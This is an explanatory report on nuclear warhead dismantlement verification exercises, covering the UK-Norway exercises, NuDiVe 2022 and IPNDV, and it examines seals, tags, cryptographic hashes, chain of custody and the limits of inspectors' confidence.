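Norway's mock weapons laboratory for the 2008 and 2009 visits was not in a high-security building, so the players could act out security and safety rules only lightly. The two governments wanted to see what would happen when a host took those rules seriously, so a third exercise followed in December 2010. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative*, a paper on further research into managed access, describes it.

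The planners chose a low-security building on one of AWE's sites and asked AWE's security and facility staff to make it resemble part of a real nuclear weapons plant. The exercise used the same invented countries as before, but this time Britain played the nuclear-armed host, Torland, and Norway played the inspecting state, Luvania. The hosts came from AWE and the Ministry of Defence. Some of the Norwegians had experience as chemical weapons or safeguards inspectors, and others had been hosts in the earlier exercises.

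The planners described the host as putting security first, having little experience of inspections, and responding to requests but volunteering nothing. They expected this to cause friction and accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied. They would count the exercise as a success if it fully explored how security affects an inspection.

It lasted three days. The teams negotiated on the first day, visited the building on the second, and spent most of the third out of role, reviewing what had happened. The task was only a familiarisation visit, for the inspectors to learn how the storage and receipt building worked, get to know the containers, think about a future monitoring system, and try out some seals.

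On the first day the inspectors expected a detailed briefing, plans of the buildings, and permission to confirm the site's location by GPS. The host refused to provide the plans because it regarded the layout as part of the site's physical security, and said that nobody, including its own staff, could take GPS readings there. The inspectors also asked to see all ten declared weapons and to know how the containers were built, but the host would not discuss the containers.

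The host limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes, citing the building's explosives and radiation rules. It also had a security motive, since a short visit by a few people is easier to control. It offered two visits so that everybody could see the room.

The host also insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment, to prevent the inspectors from taking covert measurements. But a seal that the host had supplied and fitted by itself gave the inspectors little assurance, and they argued that both sides had to be able to trust the equipment. The teams agreed to draw the seals at random and let the inspectors take a sample away. The inspectors also won the right to check the seals after fitting. Both sides recognised that the same questions applied to the device for reading the seals and to its data, but they ran out of time to discuss them.

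On the second day, the host presented a selection of seals of the agreed type, none of which had yet been inside the high-security area. The inspectors drew two sets at random. They took the first set off the site and had it analysed destructively. A member of the host team carried the second set in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in view at all times. Inside the building, host staff fitted the seals to the container and took reference photographs, and then one inspector was allowed to walk up and check the seals by hand.

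However, both sides lost sight of the seals at several points between the draw and the container. The route probably contributed, since everybody had to pass identity checks and searches, change into protective clothing, and stay on marked walkways with escorts. The escorts found the sealing hard to manage, and the participants called the process "awkward", because nobody had designed the equipment or the escorting for this job.

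The inspectors also had less time than they expected, because nobody had defined "facility" on the first day. They had understood the 75 minutes to mean time in the room with the container, but the host meant time in the whole building, including the time spent changing clothes, which took up a significant part of the visit.

This does not mean that somebody swapped a seal, but the inspectors could not show that the seals on the container were the ones they had drawn. A clear bag protects its contents only while somebody is watching it. Even if their laboratory found nothing wrong with the first set, they would still have to take the second set partly on trust. If inspectors also close the bag with a mark of their own, a minute's inattention matters much less, because they can check the closure when they reach the container.

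The UK-Norway Initiative nevertheless judged the random selection itself a success, and thought it had given both sides some confidence in the equipment. The Initiative wanted more work on how to move equipment into the building and data out of it.

### Why the inspectors had trusted the 2009 exercise more

The Norwegian inspectors met their objectives for the visit but had little confidence in the results. The British team that played the inspectors in the June 2009 exercise had been much more confident. *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative* (2010), which the two governments presented to the NPT review conference, reports that the team had a "high degree of confidence" that the declared weapon had gone through the declared dismantlement process. The team called the host's cooperation exemplary and said it had been able to use every technique it needed for an unbroken chain of custody.

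The host's control of the equipment does not seem to explain the difference, because the host also supplied the equipment in 2009, and its staff did the measuring and sealing under supervision. In 2009, however, the inspectors added their own random pattern of glitter to the host's seals shortly before use, so that the host could not exchange them unnoticed. The account of 2010 does not describe this protection.

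The two governments attributed the difference mostly to atmosphere, and concluded that a proactive, cooperative host makes inspectors more confident. This is plausible, but much else changed between the two exercises. In 2009 the inspectors made a familiarisation visit, then spent several days following the object from one stage to the next. In 2010 they had one short visit each and no building plans, and they could not identify the routes by which a host might divert material. Low confidence seems reasonable under those conditions, however the host behaved. The inspectors were also British specialists in 2009 and Norwegians in 2010, and according to the review, a country without nuclear weapons finds it hard to inspect such an unfamiliar place.

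The two teams' high confidence in 2009 should also be discounted somewhat, because they felt it "despite obvious weaknesses" in the technology, the procedures and the host's security. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The 2009 inspectors had also only assumed that their devices were sound, whereas the 2010 inspectors had partly tested the seals they doubted. The paper says that the field would ideally have some metric for confidence, and this comparison is a good argument for one.

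A year later the two governments discussed these results with officials and experts from twelve states without nuclear weapons. *The UK - Norway Initiative*, their report on the workshop, says delegates found the scenarios realistic on the whole but noted that real inspections might be more hostile than the cooperative exercises. If so, the awkward visit of 2010 may be the better guide to them. Participants widely accepted that equipment both sides could trust still needed major technological development.

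### Storage between visits

The 2010 seals went onto a container the same day and stayed there, but a detector or camera may have to wait on site for months until the next visit. MacArthur and colleagues' 2012 proposal partly addresses this by having the two sides store any copies left over from the draw under joint seal as spares.

A joint lock-up is a cabinet that neither side can open without the other finding out. It has two locks, and each side holds the key to one. This is a useful routine, but the locks would not stop a host on its own territory for long, so the inspectors rely more on the seal, which should show whether anyone has opened the cabinet.

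Spares should come from the original batch. When a detector fails halfway through a visit, the easiest solution is for the host to fetch another. But if that device was not in the batch when the inspectors made their draw, their examination of the sample at home provides no evidence about it. The sample is as good evidence about a spare from the batch as about the device it replaces, as long as the batch has stayed securely locked up.

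Each approved device also needs a tag so that the inspectors can recognise it when they return, and both sides need a copy of the list. But a tag on the outside identifies only the case. American and British specialists worked on tamper-indicating enclosures to protect what is inside. These are housings that show whether somebody has opened or cut into them. NNSA reports that the two countries gave these enclosures more attention after their 2008 exercise. Britain concentrated on an enclosure for a surveillance camera and the United States on housings with optical fibre, and both used versions in the 2011 dismantlement exercise. Afterwards the participants listed enclosures among the things that needed further work.

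Two American radiation measurement systems, TRIS and TRADS, apply the same idea on a smaller scale. In each, the computer that handles the secret data sits inside a tamper-indicating steel enclosure. The two countries have used both systems in several joint measurements and exercises.

Stored data can be in dual custody too. CIVET, an early measuring system from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, compared objects with a radiation template. Its design assumed that the two sides would encrypt the template with two keys, so neither could read or change it alone. This works well for a template, which must stay unaltered between visits and which the host cannot let the inspectors take home.

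Re-examining devices after use would give the inspectors another chance to catch an altered one. The design of the British–Norwegian information barrier largely allowed this, but the 2009 exercise did not test it. Random selection has also had only a limited trial. The 2010 exercise used it for seals, and two years later MacArthur and colleagues were still proposing it for whole measuring systems. Their proposal also included joint-sealed spares.

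Sandia National Laboratories prepared *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS* (2016) for the Quad's LETTERPRESS exercise. It describes "possible options", which are technologies that the laboratory could make available. These are proposals, and do not show how the teams at RAF Honington stored or tagged their equipment.

If the inspectors returned and doubted the lock-up, they could treat everything in it as a new batch and draw again. They would not need to find out what had happened in their absence, just as they did not need to know the history of the original batch. They would examine some of the devices at home and use others, and the arithmetic would apply as before, with a smaller N. A new draw uses up devices, which hardly matters for seals but would be expensive for germanium detectors. It would also not make measurements the inspectors had already taken with a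 doubted device any more trustworthy.

Cost may well determine how much of this a real treaty includes. MacArthur and colleagues thought that random selection, with the custody it requires, could become cumbersome and expensive if taken to extremes, and they wanted more study of how much confidence each extra step adds. They also observed that people often invoke random selection although its practicalities "are not well understood".

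## Applying seals, reading them and taking the evidence out

After the inspectors have selected their seals and brought them into the building, someone has to apply them, and the inspectors must later be able to tell whether they are the same seals and still intact. A seal shows afterwards that someone has been in, but it does not keep anyone out. The expectation that inspectors will notice a broken seal still gives the host a good reason not to break it.

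A useful seal is hard to open and reclose without leaving a trace, and hard to replace with another. Replacement is a particular problem when the host supplies the seals, because the host may be able to get more of them from the factory. An intact seal on a container may then not be the one that was there last week. The inspectors therefore need to add a tag, which is a hard-to-copy mark that identifies one particular object. They need to add it late enough that the host has no time to prepare a duplicate.

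### Glitter and blinking pictures

In the June 2009 exercise of the UK-Norway Initiative, the British specialists playing the inspectors used ordinary glitter as the tag. They brought it themselves and set it in adhesive on the host's seals, working in their own room in the low-security part of the site shortly before the seals went into the secure area. The specks landed at random, so nobody, including the inspectors, could easily have reproduced the pattern.

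Host staff then applied the seals while the inspectors supervised. They put some on containers, so that the inspectors could recognise each one and see whether anybody had opened it. They put others on the inside of the rooms, to show whether anybody had used another way out during the dismantling. They applied these room seals immediately after the inspectors had swept the rooms with radiation detectors to check that no material was already hidden there.

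The teams photographed the glitter on each seal, and the inspectors took the images back to their own room to compare them. They used a blink comparison, in which a screen alternates between the old and new pictures in the same position. If the pattern is the same, the picture appears to stand still. A speck that has moved seems to jump, which people notice much more easily than a small difference between two pictures side by side. The inspectors could use their own software because they compared the images outside the secure area, where the host did not have to approve every computer.

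The two governments reported that the blink comparison was very effective, but the participants disagreed about how much to rely on human judgement in evaluating data. They suggested automating the comparison. A program would apply the same standard to every seal, although both sides might then want to examine the program.

The seals caused more trouble, because some started to peel off the painted walls. A seal that has come loose by itself may look much like one that somebody has lifted, so an honest host could come under suspicion. The two governments concluded that inspectors have to consider the surface as well as the seal. Surfaces had been one of the points the two teams negotiated.

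The inspectors could put a seal almost anywhere, but they found it difficult to photograph the glitter in awkward positions, and a seal without a good reference photograph is of little use. The large number of seals also took a long time to apply and check. The inspectors found it almost impossible to seal vehicles to their satisfaction, probably because vehicles have so many doors, panels and cavities.

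The two governments thought this method might be adequate if inspectors relied on it only for a short time. Over a longer period, a host with a state's resources could find and exploit any weakness, and the governments wanted new ideas for that case. The exercise gives reasonable support for using glitter seals on a container that inspectors will see again the next day, but much less support for using them on one stored for a year.

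### Stricter rules at Jülich

The Franco-German NuDiVe exercise used a similar method when it returned to the Jülich research centre in Germany in April 2022. Experts from 11 countries played the two teams. The organisers had written down every step, and the *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* contains the rules.

Four people applied and recorded each seal. An inspector pointed to the spot, and a member of the host team cleaned it if necessary, stuck the seal on and covered the right half with reflective particles, leaving the bar code readable. A second host photographed the seal squarely from about 30 centimetres away. The inspector looked at the picture and could ask for another if it was blurred or incomplete. The first host read the seal's number aloud, and a second inspector wrote it down. Whenever the teams broke a seal, they stuck it on a sheet and noted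 the time and the place it had come from.

So the host now applied the particles as well as the seal, inside the secure area. The inspectors relied on having watched the host make the mark, on the randomness of the particles, and on the photograph, rather than on having made the mark themselves. This is easier for a host to accept, because the inspectors handle nothing, but it makes it more important to keep the photograph safe.

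The cameras needed protecting too, so the teams used two and photographed the seals on each with the other. They stored the cameras and spare seals in a sealed box between uses. Because the cameras could not photograph the box's seal from inside it, the rules required the host to prepare that seal first, including its particles, and photograph it before use. An inspector then kept the seal in sight while the host copied the pictures from the memory cards, put the sealing kit away and sealed the box.

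These rules dealt with most of what could go wrong with a single seal, but they made the process slow. On the first full day of inspection, the inspectors finished only two of the three steps they had planned. According to the host's daily report, checking old seals and applying new ones took longer than expected, even though the scenario assumed, to save time, that many seals were already in place from an earlier inspection. The evaluators also found that photographs of the particles were still inconsistent where a camera was hard to use, the same difficulty the British team had reported 13 years earlier.

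### Fibre-optic and electronic seals

The container that was to hold the plutonium after dismantling got a more elaborate seal, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS). According to the *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, the IAEA uses it heavily at civilian nuclear sites. The host threads a fibre-optic cable through eyelets on the container's lid and plugs both ends into a small electronic unit. A laser checks that the loop stays closed. If anybody opens the loop, the unit records the date, the time and how long it was open.

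To read the seal, the host connects it by cable to a laptop with a reader program and a cryptographic key on a USB device. The inspector checks that the serial number on the screen matches the one recorded for the seal and that the log contains only the entries both sides expect. When the host closes the loop, a light on the unit flashes three times. The inspector then confirms on the laptop that the seal is closed and notes the time.

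The log is the main advantage over an adhesive seal, which can show that somebody opened a container but not when. If a radiation alarm forced the host to open a container one night, a broken adhesive seal would leave the inspectors with only the host's account of when this happened. An EOSS log might show that the loop was open for six minutes at two in the morning, and the inspectors could compare those times with the alarm records and any camera footage.

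The main disadvantage is that inspectors cannot read the seal without a computer. In 2010, the British and Norwegian governments wrote that hosts would probably let notes and photographs of seals leave a sensitive building, but were unlikely to approve moving computers or electronic equipment. A host will want to certify the laptop and the inspectors will want to authenticate it, so the two sides will face all the difficulties of agreeing on a radiation detector again, for a device that only reads a seal. In 2022, the teams had not done this for the EOSS laptop, which belonged to an employee of the host and failed when they needed it to seal the plutonium container.

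The IAEA has had to weigh similar trade-offs at civilian sites, where by its own count it had more than 23,000 seals in place. Closing one type, COBRA, cuts some strands of a fibre-optic cable at random, and a camera records the pattern of light through the remaining strands as the seal's mark. The IAEA used about 2,000 of these a year, typically with a metal seal for greater reliability. EOSS can also report remotely and work with video surveillance, which saves the agency trips, but a host is unlikely to allow a live link out of a building that contains warheads.

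The agency has also introduced a newer seal with no electronics. Its parts are etched with unique patterns, which inspectors photograph with a special reader and compare with earlier pictures. IAEA staff say that inspectors get a result on site, whereas they had to send the older copper and brass seals back to Vienna. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the seal needs no batteries, tools or maintenance.

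Neither the 2009 exercise nor NuDiVe published the cost or time per seal, so the first two rows of this comparison are rough judgements.

| | Adhesive seal with random particles | Etched passive seal | Electronic fibre-optic seal (EOSS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap materials, but a lot of staff time | Moderate, with no maintenance | Highest for each seal, with upkeep and a reader |
| Time to read | Slow, because each seal needs a good photograph and a comparison | Quick, with a result on site | Quick once the laptop is working |
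| Lifetime | Short, and dependent on the surface | Long, with no battery to run down | Long, but limited by battery and software |
| Dependence on a reader | Low: a camera and a screen | High: a special reader | Very high: a laptop, a program and a key |
| Shows when somebody opened it | No | No | Yes |

Designers of one American electronic seal wanted its battery to last at least five years, but a seal's lifetime depends on more than its battery. *Lifecycle Study of the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS)*, by Smartt, Brotz and colleagues, examined what would keep EOSS reliable over the following decade, from the operation of a German reactor to its decommissioning, and identified possible upgrades. An arms control treaty might have to last even longer, and its parties would need to agree on every upgrade.

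Gov1's *New nuclear seal of approval emerging* reports that laboratories have found weaknesses in some types of seal, including certain optical ones. A manager at Sandia National Laboratories has warned that one advance by an adversary can make a security technology obsolete overnight. This is one reason to combine different kinds of protection. The British and Norwegian teams also found it particularly important to use several layers of protection, and wanted inspectors to plan seals, cameras and radiation checks as a single system.

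An adhesive seal seems the better choice for doors and pipes that inspectors will check within days. An electronic or etched seal is probably justified for a container going into storage, ideally with an adhesive seal beside it that inspectors can still check if the reader breaks down.

### Notes and photographs

The inspectors need to take their evidence out of the building, and the host needs to make sure that nothing else goes with it. In 2009, the host gave the inspectors numbered notepads and pens just before they entered the secure area, collected them before the inspectors left, and read all the notes for sensitive information. Both teams signed the inspection record and held the measurement data jointly until the host officially released it for use in the inspectors' room.

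The two governments warned that individually harmless answers can become sensitive when combined, and suggested that a host might agree to requests only "in principle" until it had seen them all. Photographs of seals carry the same risk. A photograph of one seal on one pipe reveals very little, but photographs of every seal in a dismantlement room could show where all the pipes, hatches and vents are.

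However, reviewing the data gives the host a chance to alter the camera footage and the reference photographs of the seals. Joint custody helps, but someone has to keep watching the data, and a careful host may want days to examine several hours of video.

### How the hashes worked

NuDiVe's organisers dealt with this in 2022 by adding a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, the function they chose, always produces 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one pixel in a photograph gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a file that will produce a given string.

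A host and an inspector first looked through the photographs together on the camera, retook blurred ones if they could, and settled any objection that a picture showed something secret. The host then took out the numbered memory card in view of an inspector and copied its contents to the terminal, a sealed computer that also recorded the surveillance camera footage. The host compressed the files into a single archive and ran the hash function on it while the inspectors watched. An inspector wrote down the archive's name and part of the hash, and read them out to a colleague outside the secure area.

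The host could then keep the archive for as long as it wanted before handing it over on a memory card. On receiving it, the inspectors could run SHA-256 themselves and compare the result with their note. If the two matched, nobody had changed the archive since the inspector watched the host compute the hash. The host can release the hash immediately because it is short enough to say aloud and reveals nothing useful about the pictures.

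The host had to raise any objections to the photographs before computing the hash. If it removed a sensitive photograph afterwards, the archive would no longer match the hash, and the inspectors could not tell whether the deletion was legitimate. The inspectors also had to receive the same archive that was hashed, because compressing the same photographs again produces a different file and so a different hash. An honest host could easily cause a false alarm by reorganizing its folders.

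The paperwork could also have caused a false alarm. Under the procedure, the inspector inside was to record the last 12 characters of the hash and the colleague outside the last six, but the manual for the hash function called for the first 12. Two people following different pages would have found a mismatch even though the archive was intact.

Shortening the hash also weakens it. An accidentally damaged file has about a 1 in 281 trillion chance of matching on 12 characters, and about a 1 in 17 million chance on six. A deliberate match is easier to get, because a host that wanted to deceive could try many altered versions until one matched. Writing down all 64 characters would fix this and take a few minutes at most.

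Reading the hash aloud let it reach the inspectors' office without going through the host's review of their papers, in which the host could black out passages and the inspectors received only a photocopy. However, the evaluators found that communication was unreliable throughout the exercise, and that host escorts sometimes relayed messages between inspectors. A hash relayed by an escort would be much weaker evidence, because the host would have handled both the archive and the number used to check it.

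A matching hash also can't show that a picture is genuine, because somebody could have altered the camera, or swapped the memory card on the way to the terminal, before the host computed the hash. The rules therefore required seals on the cameras' card slots and had an inspector watch the cards from the moment they came out. The IAEA's newer surveillance cameras reduce this risk with cryptographic protection and built-in tamper detection. A host might accept something similar for warheads if the camera signed its pictures without encrypting them, so that the host could still see everything before it left.

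The teams ran into this limit when the inspectors asked for a picture from a gamma-ray camera, which the host had used to look for hidden radioactive sources. The procedure did not cover that picture. The teams computed its hash on the camera's own computer, which they simply declared authenticated on the spot. The inspectors could show that the picture had not changed since it was hashed, but had no independent reason to trust the computer that produced it.

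### Data that stays with the host

Some data, such as the radiation template of a real warhead, can never leave the site. The host has to keep the template, even though the host is the party that might want to change it.

TRIS, the American measuring system that the NuDiVe teams used, deals with this by signing the template. Each side supplies a random number on a small memory token, and the machine generates a pair of matching cryptographic keys. It signs the template with the private key and stores the signed template on a token that stays with the host. The inspectors take away the public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one. At the next measurement, the machine uses the inspectors' key to check the signature before it compares anything. If the host had altered the template or replaced it with one from another source, the check would fail.

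This moves most of the trust from the stored template to the machine, so custody of the machine becomes very important. The evaluators, Leesa Duckworth, Ichiro Akiyama and two colleagues, noted that continuity of knowledge over TRIS had lapsed during the exercise. They considered this far more serious than the possible loss of one warhead's plutonium, because a compromised machine could allow all later dismantlements to be faked.

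### The inspectors' own storage device

The worst mistake with data in 2022 came on the busiest day of the inspection, when the inspectors asked the host to transfer some files using a storage device that they had brought in. The host plugged it into the terminal, copied the files and returned the device. The *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* calls this a serious breach of the agreed procedure, because nobody had authenticated the device or knew what was on it, and connecting it put the terminal's software at risk.

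The host had connected an unknown device to a computer inside its own weapons plant and then let the inspectors carry the device away, which certification is meant to prevent. The inspectors had given the host grounds to dispute anything the terminal produced afterwards, including the surveillance footage, since the same machine recorded the video and computed the hashes. Hashes that the inspectors had already written down would still show whether the older archives had been altered, but later hashes would be only as reliable as the software that computed them.

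This was unnecessary because the procedure already provided for numbered memory cards from the sealed storage box. The request looks like an attempt to save time on a long day, and the host presumably agreed for the same reason. Neither team mentioned the incident in its inspection report, although both wrote at length about a mistake with the plutonium container. They had been trained to watch a container closely and seem to have been much less alert to a computer.

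A treaty could make the rule easier to follow by leaving no room for discretion. Only blank cards from the jointly sealed stock would go into the terminal, and seals would cover any other ports. If the teams ran out of cards, they would delay the transfer.

### Deciding what to seal

The British team that played the inspectors in 2009 said afterwards that it should have planned its seals better, by considering the area more thoroughly instead of rushing to finish the work. The team wanted to begin with a threat assessment covering how a host might divert material, how likely each method was, and how much confidence a particular seal or camera would add. It also warned that floor plans would probably lack the three-dimensional detail needed for this, so the inspectors would have to see the rooms first.

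The idea was not new to them. A month earlier, Reistad, Burjan and colleagues had told NPT members in *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2009) that the key was to find the weak links in the chain of custody and strengthen them with tags and seals. The inspectors had set out to look for such weak links on their first visit in December 2008. By June they had a timetable to keep and a host waiting, and sealing everything may have felt safer than deciding what to leave unsealed.

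The NuDiVe evaluators made a similar complaint in 2022. Inspectors spent too much time on features that may not have needed seals, because they believed they had to seal every possible diversion route. Nobody had told them how large the plutonium component was, so they could not tell whether it would fit through an air hose. The organisers had excluded some features of the building from the exercise at the start, and later had to exclude more to keep it moving. Evaluators of the first NuDiVe exercise, in 2019, had already criticised the time spent on sealing and recommended ranking inspection tasks by risk.

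A plan might save several hours, by a rough calculation. If inspectors find 60 openings in a dismantlement room, and a team of four needs five minutes to apply, photograph and record each seal, sealing every opening would take five hours. If the component is too big to fit through 45 of them, only the other 15 need seals. Sealing those would take an hour and a quarter, and every later check would be shorter too.

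To rule out those openings, the inspectors need to know the component's minimum size, which the host may regard as secret. The host could declare a size well below the real one. The inspectors would then seal some openings unnecessarily, but they would still seal every opening large enough for the component, and the host would reveal very little. They would also need to consider whether somebody could cut the component up, though this would be harder to do unnoticed and would probably leave traces that a radiation sweep could find.

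The 2022 evaluators recommended planning the seals together with the radiation sweeps. If everyone who leaves a room has to pass a detector that would pick up plutonium, a seal on a cupboard inside the room adds little compared with a seal on a hatch that bypasses the detector. Inspectors also cannot seal anything that the host must use during the work. In 2009, the host had covered some of its dismantling tools to hide their design, and the inspectors could neither look under the covers nor seal them. The two governments left that problem for further thought.

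Inspectors can also save time when they check the seals. On the last day at Jülich, the teams documented only a fraction of them. This is sensible if the inspectors choose the seals at random. Checking a third of the seals gives a one in three chance of finding a single broken one, and a better chance if several are broken. But inspectors should always check the seals on the most likely diversion routes, which they can identify only if they have assessed the threat beforehand.

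## Keeping custody while the warhead is taken apart

A seal protects a container only while the container stays shut, and the host has to open it to dismantle the warhead. The inspectors are not allowed to watch, because the parts, the tools and even the order of the work could reveal how the weapon is built. For hours or days they can neither see the item nor rely on a seal around it. In *IPNDV Prepares for Nuclear Disarmament Verification Exercises*, Alexandre Quinet of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces says the parties have to break the chain of custody here for a time without damaging the inspectors' confidence, just when the host is most worried about secrecy.

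Since the inspectors cannot follow the warhead, they keep track of the room and reason by elimination. If the room held no fissile material beforehand, only the warhead brought any in, only one container carried any out, and none remains in the room, then the material in that container must have come from the warhead. The UK government's research programme defines chain of custody in much the same way, as techniques that give confidence that what emerges from dismantlement came from the object authenticated at the start.

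The argument fails if any one of those statements is false. If the host had hidden other plutonium in the room, for example, that plutonium could leave in the declared container while the warhead's material stayed behind. So most of the procedure is meant to show where fissile material is absent.

### What the inspectors do, in order

The inspectors begin by sweeping the empty room with hand-held detectors for gamma rays and neutrons. Materials that stop one kind of radiation well are often poor at stopping the other, so it is harder to hide a source from both. As soon as they finish, they seal every opening the host will not need, and the host uses as few doors as possible. They then check every person, tool and container that crosses the boundary in either direction. The only exception is a sealed container that the host declares to hold the weapon or its core, because its contents would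 set off any detector.

The weapon arrives in such a container. The inspectors check the container's tag and seal, and measure its contents through the information barrier to confirm that they fit the declaration. Then the host takes the container inside while the inspectors wait at the boundary.

When the work is finished, the host presents several containers. One holds the fissile core, or pit, which the inspectors measure through the information barrier and have sealed immediately. The others hold the casing, electronics, explosives or waste. These need no barrier, because a container without fissile material has no secret radiation signature. The inspectors can use an ordinary detector and see the full reading, which should show nothing above natural background. They also check the people who leave and sweep the room again.

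The order of these last checks matters. Experts who discussed the procedure in 2017 suggested sweeping the room after the core has left but before the other containers go, so that the sweep covers the containers too. Inspectors would then have a second chance to find anything that a check at the door might miss.

### Torland and Luvania, June 2009

The June 2009 exercise of the UK-Norway Initiative took a mock warhead through all of this. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state that had announced it would dismantle its last ten Odin gravity bombs. Britain played Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons that had come to check one of them. *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten, 2011), a talk by the chief scientist of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes the Odin as a pretend 30-kiloton plutonium bomb. Radioactive cobalt-60 stood in for the plutonium.

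The cobalt-60 used as a substitute for plutonium gives off strong gamma rays, which are easier to detect through a container than plutonium's. It gives off no neutrons, so the neutron sweeps could not have found it.

The teams had agreed the plan during the inspectors' first visit in December 2008, including what to do if a fire alarm forced the host to move the warhead in a hurry. The British team wanted two independent protections at every point, so that if one failed, the other could make up for it. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) reports that the agreed text still lacked detail in several areas, and that the planners had to step out of their roles and meet again to fix it. The report was written for VERTIC, a British non-governmental organisation that acted as independent observer of the exercise.

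The dismantling took several days. Torland's staff took the physics package, which contains the explosive and the pit, out of the bomb casing. They then separated the pit from the explosive in another area and took the pit to a monitored store. They used a different sealed container at each stage and locked the item in a secured interim store every night. The inspectors used the information barrier four times, and each time it gave the expected green light.

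The second layer of protection, the cameras, proved useful once, by accident. Someone who worked in the building and knew nothing about the exercise pulled on a sealed door and disturbed the seals. The cameras were imaginary, but the players learned what they would have shown, so the inspectors did not have to treat the disturbance as an attempt to remove something.

The inspectors were highly confident in the chain of custody, and Torland was satisfied that it had protected its secrets. This is good evidence that two teams can complete the whole sequence together, but much weaker evidence that the sequence would catch cheating, since nobody tried to cheat. Cliff and colleagues contrast the exercise with American ones in the 1960s, which did include evasion. The UK-Norway Initiative identified several moments when Torland could have diverted material, but doubted that a real host would take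 the risk, because the host could not have predicted those moments and they were unlikely to recur.

The inspectors could not seal the covers over Torland's dismantling tools. This left a more persistent gap, because the covers could have hidden a shielded radioactive source or a shielded container for carrying material out. A technical adviser at the 2017 discussion thought detectors could confirm that no fissile material was present even under covers, particularly in a small room. If so, the sweeps could largely make up for the missing seals, but someone would have to show this with realistic shielding.

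Torland also had too few people. Its facility staff were supposed to both escort the inspectors and help with the technical work, and some were unsure which job they were doing. The agreed plan was for the host's staff to take every measurement while the inspectors supervised, but according to Cliff and colleagues, misunderstandings led the inspectors to take all of them.

Inspectors will naturally trust a reading more if they held the detector themselves, so some of the inspectors' confidence in 2009 may have come from a freedom that a real host would not allow. The Initiative suggested making each escort responsible for a particular activity, object or area, and drilling everyone in the procedures. Both would help, but in a building that limits the number of people inside, more escorts would mean fewer inspectors.

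### The initialisation problem

The inspectors were confident only about the movement of the declared objects. The Initiative said that none of its measures could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. If the first container had held a dummy, the inspectors would have tracked it with the same confidence.

The inspectors had tried to narrow this gap by asking to use the information barrier on the bomb outside its container, arguing that a reading from a closed container might come from some other object. Torland refused because it suspected that they wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape, which the inspectors admitted was one of their reasons. A few of them did see the casing and check its dimensions and serial number, but the reading came from a closed container, and only the host could be sure that it held the same bomb.

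Torland also supplied redacted documents that gave a short history of the bomb, with serial numbers, dates and signatures. A state can forge such papers, and the Initiative thought they had limited value unless measurements or other evidence supported them.

Better measurements would help up to a point. The 2009 barrier tested only for the presence of the declared material, while the Trilateral Initiative's design also tested the plutonium's isotopic ratio and mass. Britain and Norway planned to add both tests. But a barrier can test for a minimum mass only if the host discloses something about the mass, so each improvement requires the host to reveal a little more. The two countries also expected that such devices would only ever show that an object is consistent with a weapon.

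Starting custody earlier may be more promising. Some experts at the 2017 discussion suggested applying tags, and perhaps recording a radiation template, when the warhead comes off its missile or aircraft. To pass off a dummy, a host would then have to put it on a weapon in service, which would weaken its own deterrent. A state with hundreds of warheads might still accept that loss for a few dummies, so this approach would discourage cheating but not rule it out. It would also require inspectors at operational bases, which a host might find as hard to accept as inspectors at the dismantling plant.

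The initialisation problem also limits what countries without nuclear weapons can contribute. The Initiative was confident that they could help maintain the chain of custody, but was unclear about their role in establishing that the first object is real. Their inspectors may not learn what makes a warhead recognisable, so they would have to depend heavily on the measuring device.

### A room within a room

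In Norway the inspectors had to secure rooms that the host had already built and furnished. For their 2011 exercise at Burghfield, the American and British teams set up a separate enclosure for the dismantling work. Tanner, Benz and colleagues explain in *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* (2014) that the enclosure created a controlled boundary, which would provide evidence if anybody diverted material, and screened the work from the inspectors.

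The enclosure combined cameras, seals, identifying tags and radiation portals with panels designed to reveal tampering. In an ordinary plant room, inspectors have to find and judge every possible way out among the pipes, hatches, painted walls and shrouded machinery. A purpose-built boundary should have far fewer openings, all known to both sides in advance. The host should also have less to cover up, because it can leave unrelated equipment outside.

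Tanner and colleagues report that the participants agreed the approach was effective but thought the individual technologies needed further development. That seems reasonable for a first attempt. However, the mock-up contained simulated explosives, and a real plant might not allow a new structure around live ones. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2017) describes safety and security procedures at such sites as "not amenable to change", and warns that limits on staff numbers and opening hours can add to the difficulty. A state planning a new dismantling plant could include the inner room in the design, which would probably be easier than fitting one into an old building.

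### Step 8 of 14

IPNDV placed dismantling at step 8 of a 14-step sequence. In steps 1 to 5, the warhead comes off its missile or aircraft, goes into storage at the base, moves to a long-term store and travels to the dismantling plant. It waits in the plant's own store in step 6 and moves to the dismantling area in step 7. After dismantling, the host moves the separated components within the plant and stores them there (steps 9 and 10), sends them to another site for monitored storage (steps 11 and 12), and moves them to a disposal facility and disposes of them (steps 13 and 14).

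In June 2017 the partners spent a day talking through steps 6 to 10. *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* (Dunn, 2017) records that they treated the process as a system, in which good evidence at one step can compensate for weak evidence at another. For example, inspectors who have followed a warhead since it left its base can tolerate somewhat more uncertainty about the room. But the partners also assumed, generously, that the host would comply fully and that the inspectors would already have authenticated their equipment.

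The partners set measurement thresholds of more than 500 grams of plutonium or uranium, with the plutonium at least 90% plutonium-239 or the uranium at least 20% uranium-235. They expected plutonium to be much easier to confirm than uranium. Uranium on its own emits little radiation that escapes a container, so inspectors might have to fire neutrons at it to get a useful signal, which raises safety concerns when explosives are nearby.

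IPNDV counts a warhead as dismantled when the host has separated its fissile material from its high explosive, so inspectors would ideally confirm the explosive too. The partners thought available instruments might show only that explosive could be present in a container. Some questioned the requirement, but most wanted to keep it. The task becomes easier after separation, because the host may allow more sensitive techniques on a container with no fissile material. Somebody also suggested that inspectors could simply monitor the host burning the explosive.

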